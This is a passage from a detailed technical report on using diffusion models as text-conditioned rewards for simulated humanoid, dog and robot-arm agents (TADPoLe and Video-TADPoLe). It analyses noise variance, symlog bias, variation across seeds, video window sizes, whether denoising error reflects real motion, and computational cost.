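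Chen and colleagues also tried fewer levels. Accuracy hardly changed on ordinary images, but it fell significantly on images that an attacker had altered to fool the classifier. An agent in training is somewhat like such an attacker, because it searches for frames that score well whether or not they show the right behaviour, though it can change the frame only by moving its body. A score based on few levels may therefore be less reliable for an agent than tests on ordinary photographs suggest.

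### Noise that differs between frames

A diffusion classifier compares several prompts for one image, and using the same noise for every prompt makes the comparison more precise. An agent has to compare different frames under one prompt, and TADPoLe draws new source noise and a new noise level for each frame. The random variation from these draws doesn't cancel between frames, so a slightly worse pose can receive the higher reward by chance.

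Using the same source noise and noise level for every frame would extend the cancellation to the agent's comparisons without extra predictions, but errors caused by that particular noise would never average out. If the noise obscured the area around the hands, "hands on hips" would be hard to reward throughout training.

Wang and Chen (2025), in *Noise Matters*, show that the choice of noise can make a large difference to classification accuracy. When they classified ImageNet images with Stable Diffusion at noise level 500, accuracy was 17.3 per cent with one random draw per image and 25.9 per cent with an average of five draws. They then trained a noise pattern to separate the categories, together with a small network that adjusts the pattern to each image. A single use of this noise gave 26.3 per cent after training on four labelled images per category, and 29.1 per cent after training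 on 16.

Their explanation is that useful noise destroys the parts of an image that identify its category, so that the prompt can help restore them. In an image of an agent, such noise would cover the limbs more than the grass.

The comparison favours the trained noise because only that noise was trained on labelled images. Noise trained on ImageNet outperformed five random draws on six of eight other datasets but did worse on the other two, by 6.7 and 3.8 percentage points. Training noise for a new pose would require labelled frames of that pose.

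### Symlog and noisy scores

TADPoLe applies symlog to the score from each draw, which makes the average reward lower than the symlog of the mean score. Suppose a weighted alignment score is 0 or 2 with equal probability. Its mean is 1, and symlog(1) is 0.69, but the average of symlog(0) and symlog(2) is (0 + 1.10)/2 = 0.55.

The difference arises because symlog flattens as positive scores increase, so an unusually high score adds less than an equally unusual low score takes away. For moderate noise, the loss is approximately

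loss ≈ σ² / (2(1 + m)²)

where m is the mean of the weighted score and σ is its standard deviation. For a negative mean, the effect is reversed and the average reward is too high. If the noise is symmetric, symlog therefore moves the average towards zero in both cases.

This can change which of two frames gets the higher average reward. A frame that always scores 0.8 has a reward of 0.59. A frame that scores 0 or 1.8 with equal probability has a higher mean score, 0.9, but a lower average reward, 0.51, so the agent would learn to prefer the first frame.

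Averaging several draws reduces this bias only if it happens before symlog. Averaging four scores before symlog cuts the variance to a quarter and the bias to about a quarter. Averaging four rewards already compressed by symlog also reduces the variance but leaves the bias unchanged. TD-MPC's reward predictor learns from compressed rewards, so longer training does not correct the bias.

### From noisy rewards to returns

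A noisy reward at one step matters less over a whole run. If the mean reward is the same at every step, the discounted return is that reward times 1 + γ + γ² + …, which is 1/(1 − γ) = 100 for γ = 0.99. Independent noise partly cancels, so its standard deviation grows only by a factor of

1/√(1 − γ²) = 7.1

For a mean reward of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the return is therefore 50 with a standard deviation of 1.4. The noise falls from 40 per cent of the mean for a single reward to about 3 per cent for the return. The result is almost the same for a run of 300 steps, where the factors are 95 and 7.1.

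To improve, however, the agent has to detect differences between behaviours. If one way of standing earns 0.01 more per step than another, its return is higher by 1, but the difference between one run of each has a standard deviation of 2.0. Averaging 16 runs of each would reduce the standard deviation to 0.5. That takes about 4,800 steps per behaviour, a small part of a training run of two million steps, so noise of this size should slow learning without preventing it.

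The settings listed by Luo and colleagues include prioritised replay, which trains more often on records where the value network's prediction was far off. A lucky or unlucky draw can cause a large error even if the prediction was good. Some of the extra training therefore goes to noise, although the algorithm partly compensates by giving frequently chosen records less weight.

### All or nothing

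The results of separate training runs differ much more than these calculations suggest. In Meta-World's Door Open task, TADPoLe's success rate was 40 per cent with a standard deviation of 49 points over ten seeds. Four complete successes and six complete failures would give the same figures, because √(0.4 × 0.6) = 0.49, so probably no individual agent had a success rate near 40 per cent. With only ten runs, the 95 per cent interval for the underlying chance of success is also wide, from about 12 to 74 per cent.

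Window Close shows the same pattern, with a success rate of 30 per cent and a standard deviation of 45.8 points, which matches three successes in ten. All ten runs succeeded on Door Close and Drawer Close. The reward used random draws on those tasks too, so random draws do not always lead to different outcomes.

The two earlier averages for Humanoid walking, 146 and 226, come from different sets of runs. Luo and colleagues averaged the first over five seeds and the second over three, in the table that compares symlog with other ways of scaling. The three runs cannot all be among the five, because the other two would then average only about 25, and the standard deviation of the five would be at least 99 instead of 48.

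The three-seed average is also higher on the other two tasks in that table:

| Task | Five seeds | Three seeds | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid standing | 254 | 267 | 2.0 |
| Humanoid walking | 146 | 226 | 2.3 |
| Dog walking | 60 | 81 | 3.3 |

Luo and colleagues do not report how much the three-seed runs varied, so the last column assumes that they varied as much as the five-seed runs. One such difference could easily be due to chance, but three in the same direction are harder to attribute to chance. Some setting may have differed between the two sets of runs, although Luo and colleagues say they kept the weights and noise levels the same.

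### Resampled noise or exploration?

Luo and colleagues attribute the variation between trained agents to the new source noise drawn at every step. They list it as a limitation and leave the search for more consistent results to future work.

Exploration could produce the same pattern. Each seed gives the agent different initial networks and different early actions. In Door Open, one agent may move the door early and receive the sparse success signal, which then outweighs the diffusion reward. Another may never open the door and learn to stay near it instead. These two runs would end at 100 and 0 per cent success even if the diffusion reward contained no noise.

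Rewards without random draws allow a partial check. VLM-RM's CLIP reward always gives the same score to the same frame. For walking, Luo and colleagues used ViCLIP, a similar model for video. The standard deviations over five seeds were:

| Task | Diffusion reward | CLIP or ViCLIP reward | Ground-truth reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid standing | 8.8 | 16.9 | 4.6 |
| Humanoid walking | 48.2 | 40.5 | 9.2 |
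| Dog walking | 8.8 | 9.8 | 3.1 |

The spread is similar for rewards with and without random draws, and the ground-truth reward gives a smaller spread in every row. This suggests that much of the spread comes from how well a reward guides the agent. But the comparison for walking is weak, because the ViCLIP agents mostly failed and the video version of TADPoLe already averages several scores for each frame.

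The Meta-World results are similar. With only the sparse success signal, the standard deviation for Door Close was 1.0 point. Adding the CLIP reward, which involves no random draws, raised it to 39.8 points. For Window Close, adding the diffusion reward raised it from 16.9 to 45.8 points. An imperfect reward can evidently make results less consistent by leading some agents to the wrong behaviour, though noise may also contribute.

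Results for poses may also look inconsistent because a prompt can fit more than one pose. "A person kneeling" fits a humanoid on one knee or on two, so two agents could learn different poses that both deserve a high reward.

Two experiments could separate noise from exploration:

- Fixed noise. Choose a few noise levels and source noises once, and use them for every frame. The reward then depends only on the frame. If runs with different agent seeds still vary as much, resampled noise is not the main cause. The experiment needs several different sets of fixed noise, since any one set could favour certain poses.
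- More draws. Train agents with K = 1, 4 and 16 and change nothing else. If resampled noise causes the variation, it should shrink as K increases.

Keeping the agent's seed fixed and changing only the reward noise would not show whether the amount of noise matters. A tiny change in one reward can lead to a different action and then a completely different run, so the results would vary even if the amount of noise hardly mattered. Increasing K avoids this problem because it changes the amount of noise.

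Both experiments need more runs than Luo and colleagues used. If 16 draws raised the success rate in Door Open from 40 to 80 per cent, an experiment would need about 22 runs per setting to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement with a standard test.

### Fixed levels in SMP

*SMP* (Mu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses the variance directly. Its method, Score-Matching Motion Priors, rewards simulated humanoids for moving naturally, using a diffusion model trained on recorded human motion instead of images. The model's input is ten consecutive frames of joint rotations, body velocities, and hand and foot positions.

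During policy training, SMP adds noise to the agent's recent motion and has the frozen model predict that noise. The basic reward is

reward = exp(−w · ‖prediction − source noise‖²)

where w is a constant. The reward is close to 1 when the model predicts the noise well and close to 0 when it does not.

Mu and colleagues argue that a random noise level makes this reward unreliable. At high noise, the model can easily predict the added noise, so the error is small for almost any motion, while the error is generally larger at low noise. A good motion scored at low noise could therefore receive a lower reward than a poor one scored at high noise, which would make the agent's value estimates less accurate.

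To reduce the variance, SMP averages the squared errors at three fixed noise levels, 22, 15 and 8 on a scale of 50, with new source noise for each. The low level proved very sensitive to jitter, and the middle levels were better for correcting larger faults. Adjacent levels gave largely redundant information, so three were enough. SMP also divides the error at each level by its running mean so that the level with the largest errors doesn't dominate. It applies the exponential after averaging. *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* (2026), which extends SMP with a component that adapts the model to the context, keeps the three levels and the running means.

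SMP produced motion of a quality comparable to the best methods that train a separate network to distinguish the agent's motion from real recordings. This is encouraging for averaging but doesn't show what averaging would do for TADPoLe, because SMP also scores a different kind of data with a model trained on human motion. SMP probably also needs averaging more, because its reward uses a single error, whereas TADPoLe uses the difference between two errors that share the same noise.

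TADPoLe could average each raw term over noise levels 417, 450 and 483 before applying the weights and symlog. In the made-up example at the start, this would reduce the standard deviation from 0.21 to 0.12. It would also reduce the symlog bias, but it would require six predictions per frame instead of two.

The running means would be harder to adopt. The reconstruction term can be negative or close to zero, so dividing by its mean could produce very large values or reverse its sign. The means also change as the agent improves, so TD-MPC, which keeps old records with their original rewards, would train on rewards with different scales. SMP uses PPO, which trains on recent experience, so its rewards are on roughly the same scale.

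## Scoring motion with a video model

A humanoid frozen in mid-stride can look exactly like one that is walking. The image version of TADPoLe scores each frame separately, so it would give both the same average reward. Luo and colleagues note that a single frame cannot show speed and sometimes cannot show direction. A picture of a dog with one paw raised could come from a dog walking forwards, walking backwards or standing still. For walking, they therefore use Video-TADPoLe, which uses a text-to-video model to score several consecutive frames together.

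### From one frame to a window

The context window, n, is the number of consecutive frames that the video model scores together. The procedure is the same as for a single image, except that the model predicts the noise in all n frames at once. Each frame gets its own source noise, but all n frames share the same noise level. The program then computes the two terms separately for each frame.

For frame k of the window, with source noise eₖ and predictions cₖ and uₖ, the terms are

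alignmentₖ = ‖cₖ − uₖ‖²

reconstructionₖ = ‖uₖ − eₖ‖² − ‖cₖ − eₖ‖²

These formulas look like the ones for a single image, but cₖ and uₖ now depend on every frame in the window, so the same frame can get different scores in different windows.

Each frame belongs to n overlapping windows, and the reward for step t is the average over all of them:

rₜ = (1/n) · Σ [symlog(w₁ · alignment) + symlog(w₂ · reconstruction)]

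The sum runs over i = 1, …, n. Window i covers steps t − i + 1 to t − i + n, and the frame that follows action t is the i-th frame in that window. Luo and colleagues use this average because they want each frame to fit the prompt whether it comes at the start, middle or end of a movement. When n is 1, the rule is the same as TADPoLe's, except that a video model replaces the image model.

For example, take n = 3 and t = 10. The simulator draws frame 11 after action 10, and three windows contain it:

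| i | Actions | Frames in the window | Position of frame 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8, 9, 10 | 9, 10, 11 | last |
| 2 | 9, 10, 11 | 10, 11, 12 | middle |
| 1 | 10, 11, 12 | 11, 12, 13 | first |

If frame 11 scores 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 in these windows (made-up values, after weighting and symlog), the reward for action 10 is 0.5.

Frames near the start or end of a run belong to fewer than n windows. The formula does not cover them, but one could average over the windows that contain them.

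### Rewards that depend on later frames

In the example, the reward for action 10 depends on frame 13, which the simulator draws only after action 12. In general, the program has to wait n − 1 more steps before it can compute a reward. This delay causes little trouble in practice because, in TADPoLe's pseudocode, the program collects a whole run before adding it to the stored records.

It does conflict with a standard assumption of reinforcement learning, which is that the reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. TD-MPC relies on this assumption, since its reward predictor receives only the current state and action. Under Video-TADPoLe, the same action in the same state can earn different rewards, depending on what the agent did before and does next. This has three consequences:

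- The reward predictor can learn only an average over the runs in its records.
- Old records keep rewards that reflect how an earlier policy would have continued.
- When the planner compares sequences of five actions, the predicted reward for the first action does not change with the four that follow.

The overall objective changes much less. Except near the ends of the run, the rewards add up to the same total as if each window were scored once, by the mean of its frames' scores. One could therefore give each window's score when the window ends, so that the reward depends only on the past. Video-TADPoLe gives parts of that score up to n − 1 steps earlier, which raises the discounted value of those parts by at most about 7 per cent when n = 8 and the discount factor is 0.99. The agent would also need its recent states as input to satisfy the assumption fully.

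### AnimateDiff

Video-TADPoLe uses the video model from *AnimateDiff* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2023). *AnimateDiff* freezes the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and inserts new layers, called the motion module, into its noise-predicting network. The image layers still process each frame separately. The motion module then compares the features at each image position across all frames, so that the prediction for one frame can draw on the others. It also receives a code for each frame's place in the sequence, because it would otherwise have no information about their order.

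Guo and colleagues trained the motion module to predict the noise in clips from WebVid-10M, a large collection of captioned videos. Many of these clips contain blur, compression errors or watermarks. To keep the module from learning these defects, they first trained a separate adapter on single frames to learn the look of the clips, and removed it after training. They also tried a motion module that used convolutions instead of attention, but it made all the frames identical.

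The complete model has about 1.5 billion parameters, of which 1.3 billion are in the noise-predicting network. About 860 million of those 1.3 billion come from Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the remaining 450 million or so are in the motion module.

The motion module does not receive the prompt directly. The text enters through the frozen image layers, which learned what "walking" means from still pictures. Because the module trained on captioned clips, it may have learned which movements go with the features these layers produce. But the gap between c and u could still mostly reflect how a walking person looks in a photograph rather than how the person moves.

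### How many frames?

Luo and colleagues tried windows of 1, 2, 4 and 8 frames and reported the best result for each task. For the dog, the best window had 4 frames. Windows of 8 or more frames consistently did worse. With these longer windows, the agent learned and repeated a coherent movement, but its pose matched the prompt less well.

The paper doesn't give the scores for the other window sizes. The scores for n = 1 would be especially useful because they would show how well the same video model works without information about motion. If 4 frames did much better than 1, that would be direct evidence that the reward responds to movement.

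The information shared between neighbouring frames, which is why the video version uses more noise, could also explain the decline at 8 frames. The table extends the earlier calculation for identical frames to windows of different sizes at noise level 550, the middle of the range for walking, assuming that AnimateDiff ran on the linear schedule. The right-hand column gives the level at which a single frame in Stable Diffusion would reveal as much:

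| Frames in the window | Equivalent level for a single frame |
|---|---|
| 1 | 650 |
| 2 | 560 |
| 4 | 450 |
| 8 | 350 |

The image version uses noise levels 400 to 500. The equivalent level for four frames falls inside that range, and the one for eight frames falls below it, where the network depends less on the prompt. This would explain why the movement stayed coherent while the pose drifted away from the text. But the true equivalent levels are higher for a moving agent, so the good match for four frames may be partly luck.

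In their 2025 study of adapted video models, Luo and colleagues nevertheless used a window of 8 frames with a stride of 4 for the humanoid, the dog and Meta-World. They chose these settings by policy discrimination, which does not measure how well an agent learns from the reward. Their higher noise levels may also have helped. By the same calculation, eight frames at noise level 700, which they used for Meta-World, reveal as much as a single frame at about level 540.

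The study does not show which window is better. Its dog-walking score for unadapted AnimateDiff matches the 2024 score, which came from a window of 4, so the comparison with the adapted models seems to change both the window and the model.

The stride is the number of steps between the starts of successive windows. The frames within each window are still consecutive. A stride of 4 produces about a quarter as many windows as a stride of 1, and each frame belongs to two windows instead of eight. If the windows start at steps 0, 4, 8 and so on, the frame after action 10 is seventh in the window for actions 4 to 11 and third in the window for actions 8 to 15.

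The reward then averages two scores instead of eight, so more of the random variation remains. A frame's position in the window also matters more. The frames after actions 8, 12 and 16 are each first in one window and fifth in another, while those after actions 11, 15 and 19 are fourth in one and eighth in another. A frame at the edge of a window has fewer close neighbours that the network can use to recover it, so the reward could rise and fall slightly every four steps even if the agent moves steadily.

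### Does denoising error track real motion?

Luo and colleagues based the reconstruction term on the idea that a diffusion model recovers natural behaviour more accurately than unnatural behaviour. Yuan, Pizzati and colleagues (2025), in *LikePhys*, tested a similar idea on 12 video models. They rendered pairs of simulated videos that look alike, except that one video in each pair breaks a law of physics. In one impossible video, a ball bounces higher than gravity permits. The test covers 12 scenarios involving solid objects, cloth, liquids or shadows, with ten variations of each scenario.

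Yuan and colleagues added the same noise to both videos at ten evenly spaced noise levels. The model then predicted the noise, using a prompt that described the normal event, and they averaged its squared error. They counted a mistake whenever the possible video did not have the lower error, so guessing would give a mistake rate of about 50 per cent. They also ran the method on IntPhys, an existing set of videos in which objects vanish, change shape or jump from place to place. The table gives the percentage of mistakes for five of the models:

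| Model | LikePhys scenarios | IntPhys |
|---|---|---|
| AnimateDiff | 60.8 | 43.9 |
| ModelScope | 52.9 | 47.2 |
| LTX | 44.7 | 47.5 |
| Wan2.1 (14 billion parameters) | 43.8 | 50.8 |
| Hunyuan | 43.6 | 30.5 |

AnimateDiff did worst of all the models on the 12 scenarios and was worse than chance on 11 of them. Its highest rate was 78.6 per cent, for cloth waving in the wind. Yuan and colleagues suggest that impossible events can be visually simpler and therefore easier to predict. In some of the impossible cloth videos, parts of the cloth suddenly freeze, and still cloth is probably easier to denoise than fluttering cloth. An agent rewarded only for low denoising error might likewise learn to stay still.

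AnimateDiff did better on IntPhys, where it came third of nine models, so its result depends heavily on the choice of videos. To test the measure, Yuan and colleagues had people rate the physics of 120 generated videos per model. The ranking by denoising error agreed moderately with the human ranking (a Kendall correlation of 0.44, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). Three automatic judges based on vision-language models reached at most 0.39.

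These results do not carry over directly to Video-TADPoLe. The simulator already prevents an agent from teleporting or passing through the floor, and the reward has to distinguish a good walk from a shuffle or a fall. The 12 scenarios contain no people or animals. Yuan and colleagues also measured only the conditional error, whereas Video-TADPoLe's reconstruction term subtracts it from the unconditional error.

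That subtraction could remove much of what the model has learned about physics. Yuan and colleagues tried eight wordings of the prompt on four scenarios and found no significant change in how well the models separated possible from impossible videos. If the models would do equally well with an empty prompt, both errors contain the same information about physics, which cancels in the reconstruction term. Yuan and colleagues did not test an empty prompt, so this is a guess.

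*Proprio* (2026), a method for making generated videos more physically plausible, gives a more favourable result. It pairs real videos with generated ones that contain a physical failure and scores both with the denoising error of the model that generated the failure. The score favoured the real video in 82.2 per cent of pairs. However, real and generated videos can differ in texture and detail as well as in physics, so this is weaker evidence about motion than a comparison of matched pairs.

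Denoising error may also be insensitive to frame order. *VideoJAM* (2025) compares a video model's loss on normal clips with its loss on the same clips with the frames shuffled. The two losses were almost the same until step 60 of generation. According to the paper, these earlier, noisier steps also determine the coarse motion in a generated video. The model was a transformer rather than AnimateDiff, but the result is a concern for any reward that measures motion at high noise.

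Some models seem to contain more information about physics than their denoising errors reflect. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports that a linear classifier using a video model's internal activations could tell plausible from implausible videos with about 81 per cent accuracy. The model's input latents did not contain this information. In *Seeking Physics in Diffusion Noise*, Tang, Zhong and Ding (2026) found that activations in the middle layers partly separate the two kinds of video even at high noise. A reward could use such activations, but someone would first have to train a classifier on labelled videos.

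The number of frames had a different effect in these tests than in Video-TADPoLe. Yuan and colleagues found that most models made fewer mistakes as the number of frames increased from 8 to 64. Their frames appear to be spread evenly over the whole clip, so extra frames add detail without covering more time. Video-TADPoLe always uses consecutive frames.

The standard Humanoid environment advances by 0.025 seconds per step, so if the agent acts at every step, eight consecutive frames cover only 0.2 seconds, a small part of a stride. The recommended settings for AnimateDiff in LikePhys are 16 frames at 16 frames per second, or one second of video. Consecutive frames played at that rate would make a humanoid walking at normal speed appear to move in slow motion. Using every second or third frame might make its speed easier to judge.

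One could test Video-TADPoLe directly, without any training, by scoring a video of a humanoid walking in the normal order, in reverse, in shuffled order and with a single frame repeated. If both terms of the reward stayed the same, the reward would depend on the poses and not on the motion.

### Other video models

In an appendix to the 2025 study, Luo and colleagues computed the same reward with AnimateLCM, a 2024 relative of AnimateDiff that generates videos with less computation. Agents trained with the unadapted AnimateLCM had an average success rate of 37.5 per cent on nine Meta-World tasks, compared with 39.8 per cent for AnimateDiff. With three seeds per task, the difference is negligible.

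The study does not include Hunyuan or Wan, which were among the best models on the LikePhys scenarios. Both predict velocity, so using them would require converting their outputs to noise predictions and choosing the noise level again. The window would also be a problem, because Yuan and colleagues ran Hunyuan on 61 frames at a time. A window of that size would make each reward depend on the next 60 steps, a fifth of a 300-step run.

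## Computational cost

During training, TADPoLe runs a large diffusion model for almost every step the agent takes, so its reward requires much more computation than a hand-written formula. The trained agent doesn't need the diffusion model to act.

For each frame, the image version of TADPoLe makes one pass through the image encoder (34 million parameters) and two through the denoising network (866 million). The text encoder has to encode the prompt and the empty prompt only once, before training starts. TADPoLe doesn't need a decoder or repeated denoising.

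Luo and colleagues trained the Humanoid and Dog agents for 2 million steps, which required 4 million passes through the denoising network. Generating one picture with guidance in 50 denoising steps takes 100 passes, so each of these runs used as many passes as generating 40,000 pictures. The Meta-World agents trained for 700,000 steps, or 1.4 million passes.

These counts assume that the diffusion model scores every step. The pseudocode computes a reward after each action, and the example commands from brown-palm include no option to skip any. However, Hansen and colleagues' default settings for the Humanoid and the Dog carry out each chosen action twice (an action repeat of 2). They use no action repeat in Meta-World. Luo and colleagues kept TD-MPC's defaults but do not list the action repeat. If it was 2 for the Humanoid and the Dog, the agent made only 1 million decisions in 2 million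 environment steps, and the counts below for those two should be halved.

### Small networks can be expensive

The image encoder has only 34 million parameters, far fewer than the denoising network, but it still takes significant computation because it applies the same weights at every position in the image and its early layers work at full resolution. For example, a layer with 128 input channels, 128 output channels and 3-by-3 filters has about 147,000 weights. On a 512-by-512 frame, it uses each weight at 262,144 positions, which takes about 39 billion multiplications.

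Stable Diffusion's standard encoder needs about 560 billion multiplications per frame, summed over its layers. The denoising network works on the much smaller latent and needs roughly 350 billion per pass. One reward takes one encoding and two denoising passes, or about 1,260 billion multiplications, of which the encoder accounts for 44 per cent. Luo and colleagues do not state the size of their frames, and smaller frames would need fewer multiplications.

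### Windows, strides and repeated draws

A video model processes several frames at once, so it helps to count frame-level passes, where one pass over a window of eight frames counts as eight. With a window of n frames, a stride of s and K draws of noise per window, the number of frame-level passes per environment step is

passes per step = 2 · K · n / s

The factor 2 covers the conditional and unconditional predictions. The table applies the formula to several settings. Its last column includes the encoder, which processes each frame only once if the program keeps the latent.

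| Setting | Passes per step | Passes per 300-step run | Passes in 2 million steps | Total work relative to the image version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image version | 2 | 600 | 4 million | 1 |
| Image version, K = 4 | 8 | 2,400 | 16 million | 2.7 |
| Image version, K = 16 | 32 | 9,600 | 64 million | 9.3 |
| Video, n = 4, stride 1 | 8 | 2,400 | 16 million | 2.7 |
| Video, n = 8, stride 1 | 16 | 4,800 | 32 million | 4.9 |
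| Video, n = 8, stride 4 | 4 | 1,200 | 8 million | 1.6 |

The counts are rounded. A 300-step run has exactly 293 full windows of eight frames at stride 1 and 74 at stride 4. The last column is too low for the video versions because it counts only AnimateDiff's image layers, not its motion module.

Extra draws add a lot of computation. With K = 16, the roughly 22 runs needed to detect a doubling of the success rate in Door Open would require nearly 500 million passes.

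### What dynamic programming saves

Luo and colleagues write that they make the video version tractable "through dynamic programming", which means storing and reusing intermediate results. They do not explain the procedure, but the reward formula suggests how it works.

Computing each reward from scratch would require running the video model at every step on all n windows that contain the frame. With n = 8, this would take 2 × 8 × 8 = 128 frame-level passes per step, or 38,400 per 300-step run.

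Most of this work is repetition, because each window contributes to the rewards of eight different steps. A more efficient program works as follows:

1. Run the video model once on each window.
2. Store the scores of the eight frames in that window.
3. For each step, look up the stored scores of its frame and average them.

This reduces the computation to 16 passes per step, an eighth of the original number. Each frame still goes through the network in eight windows, because its neighbours affect the prediction. The only way to avoid that is to use fewer windows. Luo and colleagues (2025) introduce the stride for this purpose, to keep the computation manageable for long runs.

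### Hardware and run time

Luo and colleagues ran all their 2024 experiments on a single NVIDIA V100, a data-centre GPU released in 2017. Their paper, project page and repository instructions do not give a run time. The 2025 study reports neither the GPU type nor the run time.

The operation counts allow a rough estimate. A V100 has a peak speed of about 125 trillion operations per second in half precision (16 bits per number) and 15.7 trillion in single precision (32 bits). Each multiplication comes with an addition, so one reward takes about 2.5 trillion operations. If the GPU sustains 40 per cent of its peak speed, the scoring times are:

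| Precision | One frame | 700,000 frames | 2 million frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.05 seconds | 10 hours | 28 hours |
| Single | 0.4 seconds | 3 days | 9 days |

The table gives only a rough sense of the experiments' scale. It leaves out the simulator and TD-MPC, and the actual times could easily differ by a factor of two or more. Luo and colleagues trained TADPoLe on 12 Meta-World tasks with ten seeds each. Scoring the frames of the 120 runs in sequence would take about seven weeks in half precision and over a year in single precision. They probably used half precision or smaller frames, or ran several experiments at once on separate GPUs.

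*EfficientTDMPC* (2026), a recent relative of TD-MPC, reports 47 minutes per 100,000 decisions on an A100 with an action repeat of 2. At that rate, the learning algorithm would take about eight hours for 2 million environment steps. With the same action repeat, TADPoLe would score 1 million frames for those steps, which would take about 14 hours in half precision on a V100, an older and slower GPU. The diffusion model is therefore likely to account for a large part of the total computing time, but TD-MPC's share is not negligible.

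Memory is less of a problem. The encoder, the denoising network and the text encoder have about 1.24 billion parameters in total, which take up 2.5 gigabytes in half precision and 5 in single precision, while a V100 has at least 16 gigabytes.

### Compared with CLIP

A CLIP reward needs one encoding of the prompt and one pass through an image encoder per frame, which adds up to 2 million passes in a full run. For their VLM-RM baseline, Luo and colleagues used the largest CLIP model from the original work, which they report has about 1.3 billion parameters.

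This CLIP model divides a picture into 256 patches and uses each weight about once per patch. If all 1.3 billion parameters belonged to the image encoder, a frame would take about 330 billion multiplications, roughly a quarter of the number for a TADPoLe reward. The diffusion reward therefore probably takes a few times as much computation as the CLIP reward. If TADPoLe averages K = 16 random draws, its score takes about 35 times as much computation as a CLIP score, which involves no random draws.

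For walking, the difference in passes is also modest. Luo and colleagues had ViCLIP encode eight frames at every step. With a window of eight, Video-TADPoLe makes twice as many frame-level passes as ViCLIP at stride 1 and half as many at stride 4, but its network is larger.

### Planning with the video model instead

The 2025 study also uses AnimateDiff for visual planning, which moves computation from training to use. The video model generates eight future frames from the current frame and the prompt. A small separate network predicts which action leads to the first of these frames, the agent takes that action, and the process repeats.

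Generating the frames takes 25 rounds with guidance, so each action takes 25 × 2 × 8 = 400 frame-level passes. Training a Meta-World agent on the video reward at stride 4 takes 2.8 million passes, after which the agent needs no more. In Door Close, the planner with unadapted AnimateDiff took 122 steps on average when it succeeded, or about 49,000 passes per closed door. Training an agent therefore takes fewer passes than planning once the agent has closed about 57 doors. Including TD-MPC's own computation would raise that number.

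### Scoring in batches

A GPU is most efficient when it processes many inputs at once. The two predictions for a frame can share a batch, but larger batches would have to combine frames from different steps.

The program could save the 300 frames and score them together at the end of the run. The planner does not need the current frame's diffusion score to choose the next action, and the agent learns from a run only after it is over.

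Batching does not reduce the number of operations. The *DanceGRPO Trainer* documentation for verl-omni, software that trains video generators with rewards, describes a similar option for scoring frames from several videos in one pass, but warns that larger batches use more memory and may not be faster. Luo and colleagues do not report batch sizes or compare speeds.

### Scoring fewer frames

A longer stride already does this in the video version. Luo and colleagues did not compare their stride of 4 with a stride of 1, so the longer stride's effect on learning is unknown.

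The image version could score every fourth frame and give each skipped frame the score of the nearest scored one. This should work best for tasks such as kneeling, because a pose changes little over a few steps. But four records would then share the same random error, leaving the reward predictor fewer independent draws to average. For the same reason, scoring every frame once is probably better than scoring every fourth frame four times, although both need the same number of denoising passes. Luo and colleagues report no experiments with skipped frames in the image version.

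Shorter training would also reduce the number of passes, but it may leave the behaviour unfinished. With the prompt "a person standing with hands on hips", stopping after 1.5 million steps would have saved a quarter of the computation, but by then the humanoid had only learned to stand. It placed its hands on its hips by the end of training.

Using policy discrimination to search for good settings saves even more computation. Testing one combination of noise level, window and stride by training an agent takes about 8 million frame-level passes at stride 4. Policy discrimination with two 300-frame videos takes about 2,400 passes, over 3,000 times fewer.

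### Lower precision

Half precision is the simplest way to speed up the diffusion model on a V100. Luo and colleagues do not say which precision they used.

Rounding to 16-bit precision mainly puts the alignment term at risk, because that term depends on a small difference between two predictions, c and u. Their entries are typically around 1 in size, and the published weights suggest that they differ by about 0.03 or less. Near 1, neighbouring numbers in the standard 16-bit format are about 0.001 apart. Rounding both predictions adds about 0.0003 to the weighted alignment term, which is negligible.

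Another 16-bit format, bfloat16, covers a wider range, but its values are about 0.008 apart near 1. Rounding then adds about 0.02 to the weighted term, which could matter when two poses have similar scores. These figures cover only the final rounding, and errors inside the network could be larger. Scoring a few hundred frames in both precisions, with the same source noise, would show whether the ranking changes.

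### Training a network to imitate the reward

A small network could learn to predict the diffusion score and replace the diffusion model for most frames. TD-MPC's reward predictor already does this for imagined actions. The planner uses roughly 32,000 rewards per action, and computing them with the diffusion model would take about 64,000 passes through the denoising network.

The reward predictor could also score real frames, leaving the diffusion model to score only a sample of them, perhaps those where the predictor is least certain. But the agent's behaviour changes during training, and the predictor is least reliable on poses missing from its training data. The agent could learn to exploit the predictor's errors, so the diffusion model would have to keep scoring new behaviour. Luo and colleagues do not report trying this.

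### Larger video models

The example configuration in verl-omni's documentation uses Wan2.2-TI2V-5B, an open video model with 5 billion parameters. AnimateDiff's denoising network has 1.3 billion. If computation grows in proportion to size, the newer model needs about 3.8 times as much per window. At stride 4, it would then take about as long as AnimateDiff at stride 1, or roughly six days to score 2 million steps on a V100 in half precision. A model with 14 billion parameters, such as the largest Wan2.1, would need about 11 times as much computation as AnimateDiff, and its weights alone would take up 28 gigabytes.

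A model's size is only a rough guide to how much compute it needs, as the image encoder shows. Many recent video models compress several neighbouring frames into one latent, so they process fewer numbers per frame and may need less compute than their size suggests. This compression also complicates the reward. The model no longer makes a separate noise prediction for each frame, so the program would have to give every frame in a group the same score.

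Adding a small model takes much less compute than switching to a large one. The small model that Luo and colleagues combine with AnimateDiff in the 2025 study has about 109 million parameters. In inverse probabilistic adaptation, it makes one extra prediction per window, which adds only about 4 per cent to the denoising compute if compute is proportional to model size.

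## What agents learned from the reward

Luo and colleagues used TADPoLe to train a simulated humanoid, dog and robot arm. The humanoid learned to stand almost as well as it did with the ground-truth reward. It also learned several poses that have no ground-truth reward, but walking was harder. On the robot-arm tasks, adding the diffusion reward to a sparse success signal lowered the average success rate.

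### The agents and the competing rewards

The humanoid and the dog come from the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated bodies with ready-made tasks. Luo and colleagues added the grass and sky, shortened each run from 1,000 steps to 300, and started every run with the joints in the same position. They were testing whether the agent follows the prompt, not whether it copes with different starting positions, so the results don't show whether a humanoid that has learned to kneel could do so from another position. They evaluated each agent as it was at the end of training, so they couldn't pick an earlier version that happened to do well.

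For comparison, they trained agents with the same learning algorithm and four other rewards based on text:

- VLM-RM, the CLIP reward of Rocamonde and colleagues.
- LIV, a model similar to CLIP that its developers had finetuned on videos of robot demonstrations.
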